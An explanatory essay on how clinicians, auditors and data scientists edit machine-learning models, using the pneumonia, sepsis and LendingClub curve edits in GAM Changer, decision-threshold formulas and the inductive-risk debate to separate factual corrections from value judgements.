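# Whose values does a model reflect when clinicians, auditors and other experts edit it?

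## What does it mean for an expert to edit a model?

Expert editing of a machine-learning model means that people who know a field, such as physicians, auditors or credit analysts, change how the model behaves after its developers have trained it. In a standard example from the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One of the models rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. The likely reason, according to Caruana, Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), is that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they survived more often than average. A hospital that relied on the model's predictions would have sent home patients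 whose survival had depended on prompt treatment.

It is not obvious what it means to correct the pneumonia model, because the model described its data accurately. What counts as an error depends on how the prediction will be used. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the unedited model good for health insurers but said it needed repair before it could guide treatment.

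### Edits and overrides

A physician who sees a low score for an asthmatic patient can disregard it and admit the patient anyway. This is an override, where a person rejects the model's output in a single case. The next asthmatic patient still gets the same low score. The physician can also ask for a change that raises the score of every asthmatic patient from then on. This is an edit, a change to a model, its settings or its standing instructions that affects later cases as well as the present one. The editor is the person who makes or directs the edit.

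The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, include the ability to disregard, override or reverse a high-risk system's output "in any particular situation". This wording limits the power to individual cases.

An edit has different stakes from an override because it persists. A physician who overrides a score relies on evidence about one patient, whom the physician can examine and question, and a bad override harms only that patient. An expert who edits the model works from a pattern and decides for future patients whom the expert will never meet, many of them under someone else's care. A clinician on the next shift sees a score and has no particular reason to suspect that anyone adjusted it.

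Some experts are uneasy about how far a single edit can spread. *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (2026) describes interviews and a workshop with six semiconductor specialists about a tool that would apply one correction to related entries in a technical database. They liked the idea but were wary of changing a large dataset based on a single guess about what the expert had meant. The tool's designers therefore required explicit human approval for every change. The sample was small, and the entries described chips rather than patients.

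### Redrawing a risk curve

*Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) surveys the older ways of editing a model and sorts them by whether they change the training data, the loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training) or the parameters (the numbers that training produces). Changing the parameters by hand is the most direct way, since the edit takes effect without retraining.

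It works best on models whose parameters a person can read. The pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built in 2015 is, apart from a few terms for pairs of inputs, a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up separate contributions:

g(y) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fk(xk)

Here y is the outcome, x1 to xk are the inputs (age, temperature, asthma and so on), b0 is a constant, and each f is a curve showing one input's contribution. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, g is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the model can sum the contributions, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the total score back into a probability.

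About one patient in ten in the pneumonia data died, which gives a baseline score of about −2.2. In the model, an age of 86 adds 0.35 and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. A patient with both, and average in every other respect, scores −0.85, a 30% risk of death. If this patient also has asthma, and the asthma curve contributes −0.4 (an invented figure), the score falls to −1.25 and the risk to 22%. An editor can return the risk to 30% by setting the asthma curve to zero, or raise it to 39% by redrawing the curve at +0.4, reasoning that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana and colleagues mention both repairs. The data are not enough to show which is better, because they include few asthmatic patients who went without the extra care.

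In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues introduced GAM Changer, a visual tool for this kind of repair. The editor selects part of a curve and drags it, flattens it, deletes its effect or makes it rise steadily, while side panels show the effect on accuracy and the kinds of patient involved. Two physicians on the team used it on pneumonia and sepsis models. *Editable XAI* (2026) describes a newer tool that lets people write a model's decision rules themselves and then accept or refine changes that an AI system proposes. One participant's rules improved from 66% to nearly 74% accuracy after several rounds.

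Large language models have billions of parameters and no curve for an expert to redraw. Researchers can change the models' weights directly, but *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) found that such changes often move a model only part of the way towards an expert's judgement.

### Moving the decision threshold

Someone has to decide how high a predicted risk must be before it triggers action. An editor can move this cutoff, called the decision threshold, without changing any prediction. Suppose the 86-year-old with asthma, whose predicted risk is 22%, is at a hospital that admits patients at 25%. Zeroing the asthma curve would raise the prediction enough for this patient to be admitted. Lowering the threshold to 20% would also get this patient admitted, along with every other patient between 20% and 25%, with or without asthma.

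The usual reasoning about where to put the line goes back to Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set it out with four outcomes, each of which has a value, or utility:

- U1: the patient is sick and gets treatment
- U2: the patient is healthy and gets treatment
- U3: the patient is sick and gets none
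- U4: the patient is healthy and gets none

If the probability of disease is p, treatment is worth pU1 + (1 − p)U2 on average, and no treatment is worth pU3 + (1 − p)U4. Let B = U1 − U3 be the net benefit of treating a sick person, and H = U4 − U2 the net harm of treating a healthy one. Subtracting one average from the other shows that treatment is at least as good when pB ≥ (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

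p ≥ H/(H + B)

If B is 19 times H, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If B is 9 times H, it is 1/10, or 10%. A false positive (acting on someone who does not have the condition) results in H, and a false negative (failing to act on someone who does) means losing B.

The formula can also be used to calculate the ratio from a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer but not at a lower risk, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Researchers now report such ratios routinely. In *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, a 5% threshold weights a missed malignancy about 19 times as heavily as an unnecessary referral. In *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy*, a 10% threshold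 weights a false positive one-ninth as heavily as a true positive.

The ratio is a value judgement. Patient records can show how often a biopsy causes bleeding and how long people live after a missed cancer, but not how much bleeding is worth accepting for a longer life. Using a default setting also involves a value judgement. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens* points out that a 50% threshold weights the two errors equally. Few people think a missed cancer and a needless biopsy are equally bad.

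People also weigh the same outcomes differently, and *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor to the formula to account for this. If a patient minds the harms of treatment twice as much as the 19:1 ratio assumes, the ratio becomes 9.5:1 and the threshold rises from 5% to about 9.5%. A model with one threshold for everybody will give some people treatment decisions that conflict with how they weigh the outcomes.

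Djulbegovic and colleagues also limit where the classic formula applies. Sometimes the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, and the formula counts that event twice, once as a probability and once as a loss. Their alternative compares the risk of the event with the harm of treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. This comparison also depends on how the patient weighs harm. It is arguably the right version for the pneumonia score, which predicts death.

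### Constraints and rubrics

An expert who edits a curve or a threshold sets a number and can see it. The other ways of editing a model rely on retraining, or on a language model's reading of a text, to turn what the expert wants into a change in the model's behavior.

A constraint is a rule that training must follow. Chen and colleagues write this as changing the loss from L to L + λR, where R penalises breaches of the rule and λ sets how heavily. They give the example of a public official who wants a project's chance of funding to rise with the size of the population it serves. To impose such a rule, a practitioner, the technical person who maintains the model, can add or remove training cases, add a penalty, or search only among models that comply. In another example, a lawyer says that some factor usually matters little for predicting reoffending. The practitioner could generate data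 in which the factor has no link to the outcome, or penalise the model for relying on it. The practitioner also picks λ, which determines how much accuracy the model gives up for the lawyer's point, and the lawyer has no opinion about that choice. Experts can also state how much each kind of error should count and have the model retrained with those weights. This builds a judgement like the ratio of B to H into the parameters, where a later user will not find it as a separate setting.

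For language models the nearest equivalent is a rubric, a checklist for scoring answers, which can then serve as the reward in training. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to draft rubrics for 7,034 medical questions. One physician revised each draft and a second audited the revision, and a rubric passed only when both agreed. The researchers then worked with physicians to condense the rubrics into 119 general principles, which they used to generate rubrics for 16,872 more questions without a physician writing any of those rubrics. The 111 physicians spent about 632 hours in total, or roughly six hours each, and their work helps shape answers to questions that none of them has seen.

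### Corrected drafts and standing instructions

Many clinicians now correct and sign notes that a language model has drafted from a recording of the visit. Each correction resembles an override, since it fixes one document. But if the vendor trains the next version of the model on corrected notes, the correction also edits the model, whether or not the clinician knows it.

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 such encounters from a commercial product. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition with no support in the material the model had, such as something the clinician observed but did not say aloud. The addition may well be true, but a model trained on it learns to write things for which it has no evidence. In experiments on partly simulated hospital summaries, training on raw corrections increased unsupported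 content. The researchers also separate "global" edits, which would improve notes for everyone, from "personal" ones, which reflect a clinician's own style. Filtering out the unsupported and personal edits kept much of the improvement. Whoever draws the line between global and personal edits chooses whose preferences the next model will reflect. Jeong and colleagues observe that personal style may include not only formatting but also how confidently a clinician words a diagnosis.

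Standing instructions do not change the model's parameters. Microsoft's *Personalize your AI-generated note* explains how clinicians using Dragon Copilot save style choices and section templates that apply to future recordings. Commure's *Custom Formatting* describes similar rules that apply only to one clinician's notes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, users can turn a routine, such as writing a referral letter or requesting an insurer's approval, into a reusable skill that the model follows each time. Although these instructions affect only one clinician's patients, they are still edits because they also apply to future patients. Writing an instruction takes no technical skill, but its effect depends on how the model interprets it.

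### The parties to an edit

People other than the editor have an interest in the result. The table shows the usual arrangement, but contracts and local rules vary.

| Party | Can change | Can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, who builds the model | Data, loss function, parameters, defaults, and which controls others get | The model's workings, but little of what later happens to the people it scores |
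| Deployer, the organisation that puts it to use | Thresholds, local settings, and who may edit | Local results, and as much of the model as the developer discloses |
| Editor | Whatever the tool exposes: a curve, a threshold, a rubric, a draft, an instruction | The edit and perhaps its effect on test cases |
| Affected person, about whom someone uses the output | Usually nothing in the model; may refuse, complain or appeal | The decision, sometimes a reason, seldom the edit |
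| Wider public | Laws, budgets and professional standards | Published studies and audits |

The AI Act uses nearly the same division. In the definitions that the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, a "provider" develops a system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. A "deployer" uses the system under its own authority. A deployment is one installation of a model in use, such as at one hospital or bank.

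Clinicians who use a model without editing it often see little more of it than the patient does. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal in 2024 that many end users never want to look at the model and ask only for a red, yellow or green signal. In lending, rejected applicants get a partial view of the model because American lenders must give reasons for turning them down. Two of the seven data scientists whom Wang and colleagues interviewed said this rule required them to remove counterintuitive patterns from their models.

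*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) includes a case that shows how far the parties' interests can diverge. A doctor must decide whether to prescribe growth hormone to a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no diagnosed cause for it. The boy may think two extra centimetres are worth two years of daily injections. His doctor may weigh rare side effects against a gain that might never come, and the insurer and the drug maker have opposing financial interests. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same case three times, instructing it to answer as the doctor, as the insurer and as the parents. Anyone can type such an instruction once, but in a hospital's own deployment, the hospital or the doctor will normally set the instruction that stays in place from one patient to the next.

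## What part of an expert's edit is fact and what part is value?

An expert who redraws a risk curve usually has both a belief about the world and a view about which mistakes are worse. A physician may think that a dip in the curve is an accident of the data, and also that missing a sick child is far worse than treating a healthy one. Both are reasons to raise the curve, and the edit alone doesn't show which one the physician acted on. The difference matters because other experts can check the belief against evidence, while patients and other hospitals may reasonably disagree about which mistakes are worse.

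The best-documented examples come from GAM Changer, a visual editor that Wang and colleagues presented as the first interactive tool for editing generalized additive models. They recorded what users changed and the reasons users gave.

### How the tool works

GAM Changer draws a risk curve as a series of short steps, each covering a small range of an input such as age. Interpolation replaces a selected stretch with a straight line between its ends. Alignment sets every step in the stretch to the level of the leftmost or rightmost one, or to their average. The monotonicity tool uses isotonic regression to replace the stretch with the closest curve that never falls (or never rises), giving more weight to steps with many patients.

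After each edit, the editor can check the model's accuracy on a whole sample of cases, on only the people whose scores the edit affects, or on one category such as women. The narrower checks help because changing a few steps of one curve barely changes the overall accuracy. Another panel compares the affected people with everyone in the training data and lists the inputs that differ most at the top. An editor who selects very old patients will see that women are overrepresented among them.

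A history panel saves each edit as a separate version with a time and a short note, and the editor must review every edit before saving the model. The tool drafts a note describing the change, but the editor has to add the reason. The history can therefore show that someone flattened a curve between two temperatures without showing whether they doubted the data or wanted to be cautious. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these features prevents a user from introducing a harmful bias or deliberately manipulating predictions.

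### The sepsis model

A physician on the team had trained a model on data from 26,564 children at a large hospital to predict which of them should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The inputs were age, six measurements such as temperature and blood pressure, and 83 keywords from the recorded reason for the visit, such as "fever" or "fall". The physician edited the model on a video call with three other researchers.

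They began with temperature. Predicted risk rose on both sides of the normal range, as it should, since severe sepsis can cause fever or an abnormally low temperature. But the curve also peaked around 96°F. There is no physiological reason why a child at 96°F should be in more danger than a child at 95°F, so the physician removed the peak by drawing a straight line from 95 to 96.5°F.

Between 100 and 104°F the curve was level except for a small dip from 103 to 104°F. The physician suspected that clinicians' habits caused the dip. They may have waited to see whether a fever medicine worked, so that sepsis treatment began too late for the model to count it. A lower score might persuade colleagues that these children were healthier than they were, so the physician flattened the dip. The physician also removed some smaller dips just above 104°F, imagining looking back at a child's death and finding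 that the child "didn't trigger the model by falling into one of those dips".

In one case, the physician passed over an edit that would have raised more alarms. Predicted risk wavered for children breathing 7 to 40 breaths a minute faster than normal for their age, and the physician wanted it to rise steadily. A straight line would have done this but erased a level stretch between 8 and 28, where many children have asthma or bronchiolitis and probably do not need sepsis treatment. The physician used the monotonicity tool instead, which kept it level there.

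The model represented systolic blood pressure as a difference from the normal value for the child's age. Predicted risk peaked at 15 points below normal and then fell as pressure dropped further. Very low pressure is a danger sign, but very low readings are also often faulty. Only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had a reading more than 20 points below normal. The physician raised the risk score for every reading below −15 to 0.38. Wang and colleagues write that readings below −20 are most likely errors and that the edit might increase false positives. The physician accepted that risk because a missed case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. For the same reason, the physician left a sudden jump in predicted risk at very high readings, which were also probably errors.

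The training data complicate all of these edits. The model learned to predict whether a child was treated for sepsis, not whether the child had it. (Wang and colleagues describe the temperature curve as showing the risk of dying from sepsis, which does not match the outcome they say the model predicts.) Suppose 10 of every 1,000 feverish children have sepsis and cautious clinicians treat 50. A model trained on these records gives such children a score of 5%, although only 1% have sepsis. The score already includes the earlier clinicians' preference for false positives. A physician who raises the curve to avoid missing cases adds to that caution, but cannot tell from the curve how much was already there.

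### The pneumonia model

The pneumonia model, trained on 14,199 patients, predicts death. A machine-learning researcher operated the editing tool while a physician and two others discussed each change. The model's risk score for age rose from about −0.4 for patients in their twenties to 0.5 for those in their nineties, then dropped after 100 to roughly the level of a patient 30 years younger. The drop might come from a few unusual cases, or people who reach 100 might be especially good at recovering from pneumonia. Wang and colleagues say that only further causal research could settle this. Without strong evidence that centenarians were safer, the physicians feared depriving them of care, so the team gave them the same score as slightly younger patients.

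The edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients in a sample of 5,000. This matches the tool's narrower view, where the edit affected 28 patients and the model now wrongly predicted death for two who had survived. Women were overrepresented among the 28 because they live longer.

These two errors are weak evidence against the edit. Accuracy weights false positives and false negatives equally, but the physicians did not think they were equally bad. The sample also shares the training data's flaw, since everyone in it had received the care doctors thought they needed. If centenarians survived because doctors watched them closely, a model that correctly predicted that sending them home would be dangerous would be scored as wrong on these records.

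Such patterns are common in medical data. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to show that when doctors start treatment at a fixed cutoff, the recorded risk can jump or dip even though the underlying danger rises smoothly. In the intensive-care records the paper examines, patients with moderately high creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, died more often than those with the highest levels. The use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL. An editor who suspects that treatment caused a dip can likewise check whether treatment changes near it. The paper cautions that some apparent jumps may only reflect a shortage of patients in that range, which is also a concern with only 28 centenarians.

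The team also smoothed a 4.89% jump in the pneumonia model's predicted risk between the ages of 86 and 87. They replaced it with a straight line from 81 to 87, which raised the scores of patients aged 81 to 86, who might otherwise have missed care. A line from 86 to 92 would have smoothed the jump just as well, but by lowering the scores of older patients. The belief that risk does not jump suddenly from one year of age to the next supports either line, and the team chose the one that leads to more care.

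They also set the asthma curve to zero. Wang and colleagues call this conservative because a score above the average would also have been defensible. In pneumonia records from 78 hospitals, Lengerich and colleagues found that a history of asthma lowered the odds of death by about 20%, and a history of chest pain lowered them by more than 30%. An editor who repairs the asthma curve because treatment distorted it has the same reason to examine the chest pain curve.

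### One lending curve, several opinions

Wang and colleagues also gave the tool to seven data scientists, P1 to P7, who had all built models of this type at work, and asked them to edit a model that predicts whether LendingClub applicants will repay their loans. One curve showed the effect of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. The score rose as the ratio went from 0 to 3%, stayed level until 8%, and then fell. The model therefore rated applicants with almost no debt as slightly less likely to repay than applicants with a little. The suggested tasks included raising the score for the lowest ratios.

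Five of the seven said the pattern made sense, because people with no debt often have little experience of borrowing. They still disagreed about what to do. P3 raised the low end to the level of the plateau, arguing that other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, would reflect inexperience. P7 made the same edit and explained, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." P1 kept the trend and smoothed only some small bumps. P4, who worked in healthcare, was uncomfortable raising the scores and would have wanted to ask finance experts first.

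P3's reason is a factual claim, and probably mistaken. Training fits all the curves of a generalized additive model together, so if the number of accounts is already an input, the debt curve shows what debt adds to the prediction after the model has allowed for the number of accounts. Raising the curve by hand does not move the lost information to other inputs. P3 would have to retrain the model under a constraint to find out whether other inputs could supply it. P7's reason does not depend on any of this, because P7 accepted that the pattern was real and objected to using it.

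P3 and P7, who both worked in finance, were the two who had removed counterintuitive patterns because of the American rule on explaining credit refusals. P7 wanted models that were easier to explain to rejected applicants who telephoned. The rule appears to require less. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a lender must name the factors that actually counted against the applicant, even when their link to creditworthiness is unclear to that person, but does not have to explain how or why they counted. A refusal letter could therefore give "debt-to-income ratio" as a reason to someone who has no debts. Raising the low end of the curve avoids that confusing letter and an awkward phone call. That may be a good reason for the edit, but it reflects what the lender wants more than what the regulator requires.

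P3 also worried about the power the tool gives its users: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." P2 thought it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern. In practice, P2 trained several models with different settings and picked accurate ones whose curves had the expected shape. This relies on the same expectation as editing a curve by hand, but the judgement is harder to see because P2 makes it when choosing a model.

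*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) describes a partial answer to P3's worry. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The paper's method approximates the whole set of them and can then test whether it includes a curve that a user wants. In a diabetes model, the blood-pressure curve jumped at around 60. The method found an equally good model whose curve fell steadily, as a user might request. But when the researchers specified an exact shape, no model in the set had it, and the closest one still had a small jump.

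If the edited curve belongs to the set, the data give no reason to reject the edit or to prefer it to the original. If the curve falls outside the set, the editor needs a reason to distrust the data or to disregard what they show. In the asthma case, the editors have such a reason because they know how the misleading pattern arose.

### Why a "safe" edit is a value judgement

Wang and colleagues describe several of the edits as safe or conservative, but which edit is safe depends on which error the editor considers worse. In the sepsis and pneumonia models, a safe edit usually meant raising scores, so that fewer sick patients go without care, although more healthy ones receive care they do not need. Wang and colleagues point out that false positives are the greater danger in prostate cancer screening, so they might lower predicted risks when repairing such a model.

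The threshold formula shows how much a raised score changes the balance between the errors. With B as the benefit of treating a sick person and H as the harm of treating a healthy one, the formula in terms of odds is

p/(1 − p) ≥ H/B

Suppose a hospital has fixed its threshold at 5%, which corresponds to a B-to-H ratio of 19:1. An editor adds an amount d to the log-odds of one group of patients. This multiplies their odds by e^d, so the model now triggers treatment when

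e^d × p/(1 − p) ≥ H/B

where p is still the probability before the edit. Dividing both sides by e^d gives

p/(1 − p) ≥ H/(e^d × B)

This is the rule the hospital would follow if it left the model unedited and decided that treating a sick person in this group was worth e^d times as much. If d is 0.69, e^d is about 2. The ratio goes from 19:1 to 38:1, and the effective threshold falls from 5% to 1/39, or about 2.6%. Patients in the group with a risk between 2.6% and 5% now receive treatment, while other patients with the same risk do not.

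The equivalence assumes that the model was calibrated for these patients, meaning that about 5 in 100 of those with a predicted risk of 5% had the condition. If the model had been giving them half their true odds, the same edit would correct that error and leave the ratio at 19:1. We therefore can't tell from the size of an edit whether the editor corrected a fact or changed a value unless we also know how accurate the model was before the edit.

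Asthma shows why this can be difficult to establish. A 20% reduction in the odds is about −0.22 on the log-odds scale, so deleting the effect adds 0.22 for asthmatic patients. The unedited model was calibrated to the risk of death among patients who received the usual intensive care, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs the risk without that care. The old score was too low for that decision, so most of the edit is a correction. If the model had been calibrated for that decision, the edit would have been the same as multiplying B by 1.25 for these patients.

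The blood-pressure edit is harder to defend in this way. A preference for false positives applies to every child, whatever their blood pressure, and a sensible threshold already takes it into account, so it gives no extra reason to raise the scores of children with very low readings. To justify that, the physician would need to believe either that these children are in more danger than the model predicts or that missing sepsis in them is worse than missing it in other children. The first may be true of the children whose readings are genuine. For the readings that are errors, the edit counts the same preference twice. The edit makes more sense if the physician can't control the threshold, or expects the hospital to set it too high, because editing the curve is then the only way to act on the preference.

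Putting caution in the curve also has side effects. A child with a 2.6% risk now appears to have a 5% risk, and a clinician will take that number as a prediction. If the hospital later decides to double the weight on missed cases and lowers its threshold to 2.6%, the weight will have been doubled twice for children in the edited group. Their ratio becomes 76:1, and they receive treatment at a risk of about 1.3%.

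### Reversing the costs

One way to help separate the two kinds of reason is to ask whether the editor would still make the change if the weights given to the two errors were reversed. For a hospital that considers a missed case 19 times as bad as a needless treatment, the reversal would move the threshold from 5% to 95%. An editor who would still make the change is not relying on the original weights. Wang and colleagues come close to applying this test when they say they would edit the sepsis model differently if they preferred false negatives. They do not apply it to each edit, but the reasons they report suggest what some of the answers would be.

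The physician would almost certainly still remove the peak at 96°F. The reason for removing it was that a slightly low temperature is no more dangerous than a lower one, which doesn't depend on how harmful an error would be. The edit also lowered some children's scores, even though the physician generally preferred to err on the side of treatment. An edit that goes against the editor's own preference is especially likely to rest on a factual belief.

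The low blood-pressure edit probably depends on the editor's values, at least for readings below −20. Wang and colleagues thought most of these readings were errors, and the stated reason for raising the scores was that false positives were preferable, so an editor who feared false positives would have left the scores low.

Deleting the effect of asthma passes the test, because asthmatic patients survived because of intensive care, however bad a needless admission is. Reversing the costs might still affect what the editor puts in place of the old effect. An editor worried about missed cases could argue for a score above the average, while one worried about needless admissions would want firm evidence before going above zero.

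The edit for centenarians mixes fact and value. The physicians had a factual reason to doubt the drop in risk, since it rested on very few patients. But they did not know that the drop was false, and they resolved the doubt by asking which mistake would be worse. If they had thought the other mistake was worse, the same doubt could have led them to keep the drop until someone proved it wrong.

P7's edit passes the test even though it is plainly a value judgement. P7 thought it wrong to punish people for having no debt, and would presumably think so whatever a bad loan costs compared with a lost customer. The test only detects values about the costs of errors, so it needs a second question: would the editor withdraw the change if good evidence showed that the pattern was real? P3 ought to, because P3's argument was about what the other inputs could predict. P7 had already accepted the pattern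 and changed the curve anyway.

*The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, by the philosopher Heather Douglas, draws a similar line between an indirect role for values, in which they help decide how much evidence is enough, and a direct role, in which they stand in for evidence. Douglas accepts only the indirect role, because wanting something to be true does not make it more likely. One sign of the direct role is that new evidence has no effect on the expert's claim. By this standard, P7's edit is improper if the lender presents the score as a probability of repayment, but acceptable as a policy of not holding a lack of debt against anyone.

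### Can experts leave values out?

The centenarian edit is an example of what philosophers call inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) made the influential argument that values cannot be kept out of scientific reasoning. Many of his contemporaries held that values might influence the choice of a research topic but had no place in the reasoning itself. Rudner pointed out that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison, but much less sure that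 a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

Rudner thought this applied throughout science, including to the significance levels statisticians choose. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a certain rate of error, and the data don't determine what that rate should be.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, but concluded that scientists should therefore not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to children, and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough to vaccinate the monkeys but not the children. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, at least one of them may get the wrong answer. Adopting the strictest standard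 does not help, because it is too strict for everyone else. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist instead report how probable it is that the batch is free of active virus, and let the physician and the veterinarian decide for themselves.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% accepts the hypothesis that it is 90%, and so must again decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it. Another was that his view does not match how scientists work. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. Jeffrey still rejected the idea that scientists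 accept hypotheses, because nobody can accept one in a way that suits every later decision.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) observes that the idea of value-free science has lost ground among philosophers since about 2000. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts some of the criticism of Rudner but argues that scientists who advise policy makers must make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they have to report their results.

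The argument also applies to judging how good a model is. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest in which researchers tried to predict people's life outcomes and scored low. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could deprive people of useful policies, while wrongly concluding that they are easy to predict could lead governments to waste money on algorithms that do not work. Anyone who draws either conclusion from the scores has to weigh these risks.

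### How far Jeffrey's reply helps an editor

Jeffrey's advice suits risk models better than it suits most science, because these models already produce probabilities. An editor can try to make the curve as accurate as possible and leave judgments about how bad each kind of error is to the threshold, where other people can see and change them. The physician who edited the sepsis model could have left the scores for implausibly low blood pressure alone and asked the hospital to require staff to repeat any such reading. Sick children whose low readings were real would still get attention, and nobody would see an inflated risk.

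This would remove the value judgement from the blood-pressure edit but not from the others, because somebody still has to choose which event the probability describes. For an asthmatic patient, an insurer needs the risk of death after the usual care, while a hospital deciding on admission needs the risk if the patient is sent home. Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian could share one number because they were asking the same question about the vaccine, but the insurer and the hospital need different numbers, however carefully they set their thresholds. The sepsis model has a similar problem, since it predicts what earlier clinicians did, but its users want to know who is ill.

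Thin evidence is a further difficulty, because even an editor who only wants to report probabilities has to draw a curve, and the records of 28 centenarians or 19 children with very low blood pressure fit many curves. Douglas describes almost the same problem in toxicology. Researchers who have tested a chemical at high doses must estimate its effects at low ones. They can assume that harm falls in a straight line to zero, or that there is a dose below which the chemical does no harm. Both assumptions are simple and biologically plausible, and the data may not favour either. Assuming a straight line generally gives the public more protection, while assuming a safe dose protects industry from needless regulation. Whoever picks one has chosen which error to risk, even if the result appears in a report as a plain estimate.

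An editor could show a range instead of a single curve, and GAM Changer does display the model's uncertainty as a band around each curve. A range helps a person weighing a decision, but not an automatic alert, which needs one number to compare with the threshold. Jeffrey's essay illustrates this kind of choice with the ice on a lake. A person unsure of the ice can bet a little or a lot on its strength, but someone who tries to skate on it "cannot arrange to fall in only part way".

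Douglas recommends stating the value judgement openly where the evidence is insufficient. For the centenarians, the team could write in the history panel note that the sample contained only 28 such patients, that the cause of the drop was unknown, and that it raised the scores because it considered a needless admission less serious than a missed one. The team could add that it would restore the drop if a study found that centenarians survive pneumonia unusually well without extra care. A hospital that weighs the two mistakes differently could then reverse the edit without disputing any of the medicine.

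## Do experts share the values of the people they serve, or of one another?

A hospital can learn from a note in the edit history which mistake the editor considered worse, but not whether its patients agree or whether another physician would have made the same edit. Researchers have studied both questions, mainly in medicine.

### Strokes and bleeds

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Warfarin and aspirin lower the risk but make bleeding more likely, so whether to treat depends on how many extra bleeds are worth accepting to prevent a stroke. In *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, Devereaux, Fahey and colleagues (2001) put this question to 63 physicians in Nova Scotia who treated the condition and 61 patients at high risk of developing it. The researchers used a probability trade-off tool, which varies the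 odds until a person's choice switches. The table gives the average answers per 100 patients over two years.

| | Patients | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest prevented strokes that would justify warfarin | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Fewest prevented strokes that would justify aspirin | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable with warfarin | 17.4 | 10.3 |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable with aspirin | 14.7 | 6.7 |

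The patients required less benefit from treatment than the physicians did and accepted more harm. Only the difference in how many strokes the two groups required aspirin to prevent was small enough to be due to chance.

A gap of this size would move a decision threshold a long way. Suppose a hospital's model suggests warfarin to anyone whose two-year risk of stroke is above 5%, and that this threshold suits the average physician. In the formula that Djulbegovic and colleagues give for preventive treatment, the threshold is proportional to the harm of treatment. If bleeding is the only harm, the average patient's tolerance for bleeds puts the threshold at 5% × 10.3/17.4, or about 3%. The answers about prevented strokes put it at 5% × 1.8/2.5, or 3.6%. Either way, the model would not suggest warfarin to some people for whom the average patient would want it.

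*Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* (Okumura, Inoue and colleagues, 2015) found that patients gave more weight to avoiding a stroke, relative to avoiding a bleed, than physicians did. The study used a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose between made-up treatments with different risks and researchers work out from the choices how much each risk matters. The 152 patients treated a disabling stroke as 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull, and 16 times as important as a less serious bleed that still needed attention. The 164 physicians gave the stroke and the major bleed equal importance, and rated the stroke 2.7 times as important as the less serious bleed. Some authors worked for Janssen or Bayer, which sell anticoagulants and have an interest in showing that patients will tolerate bleeding. Devereaux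 and colleagues had reached a similar result 14 years earlier.

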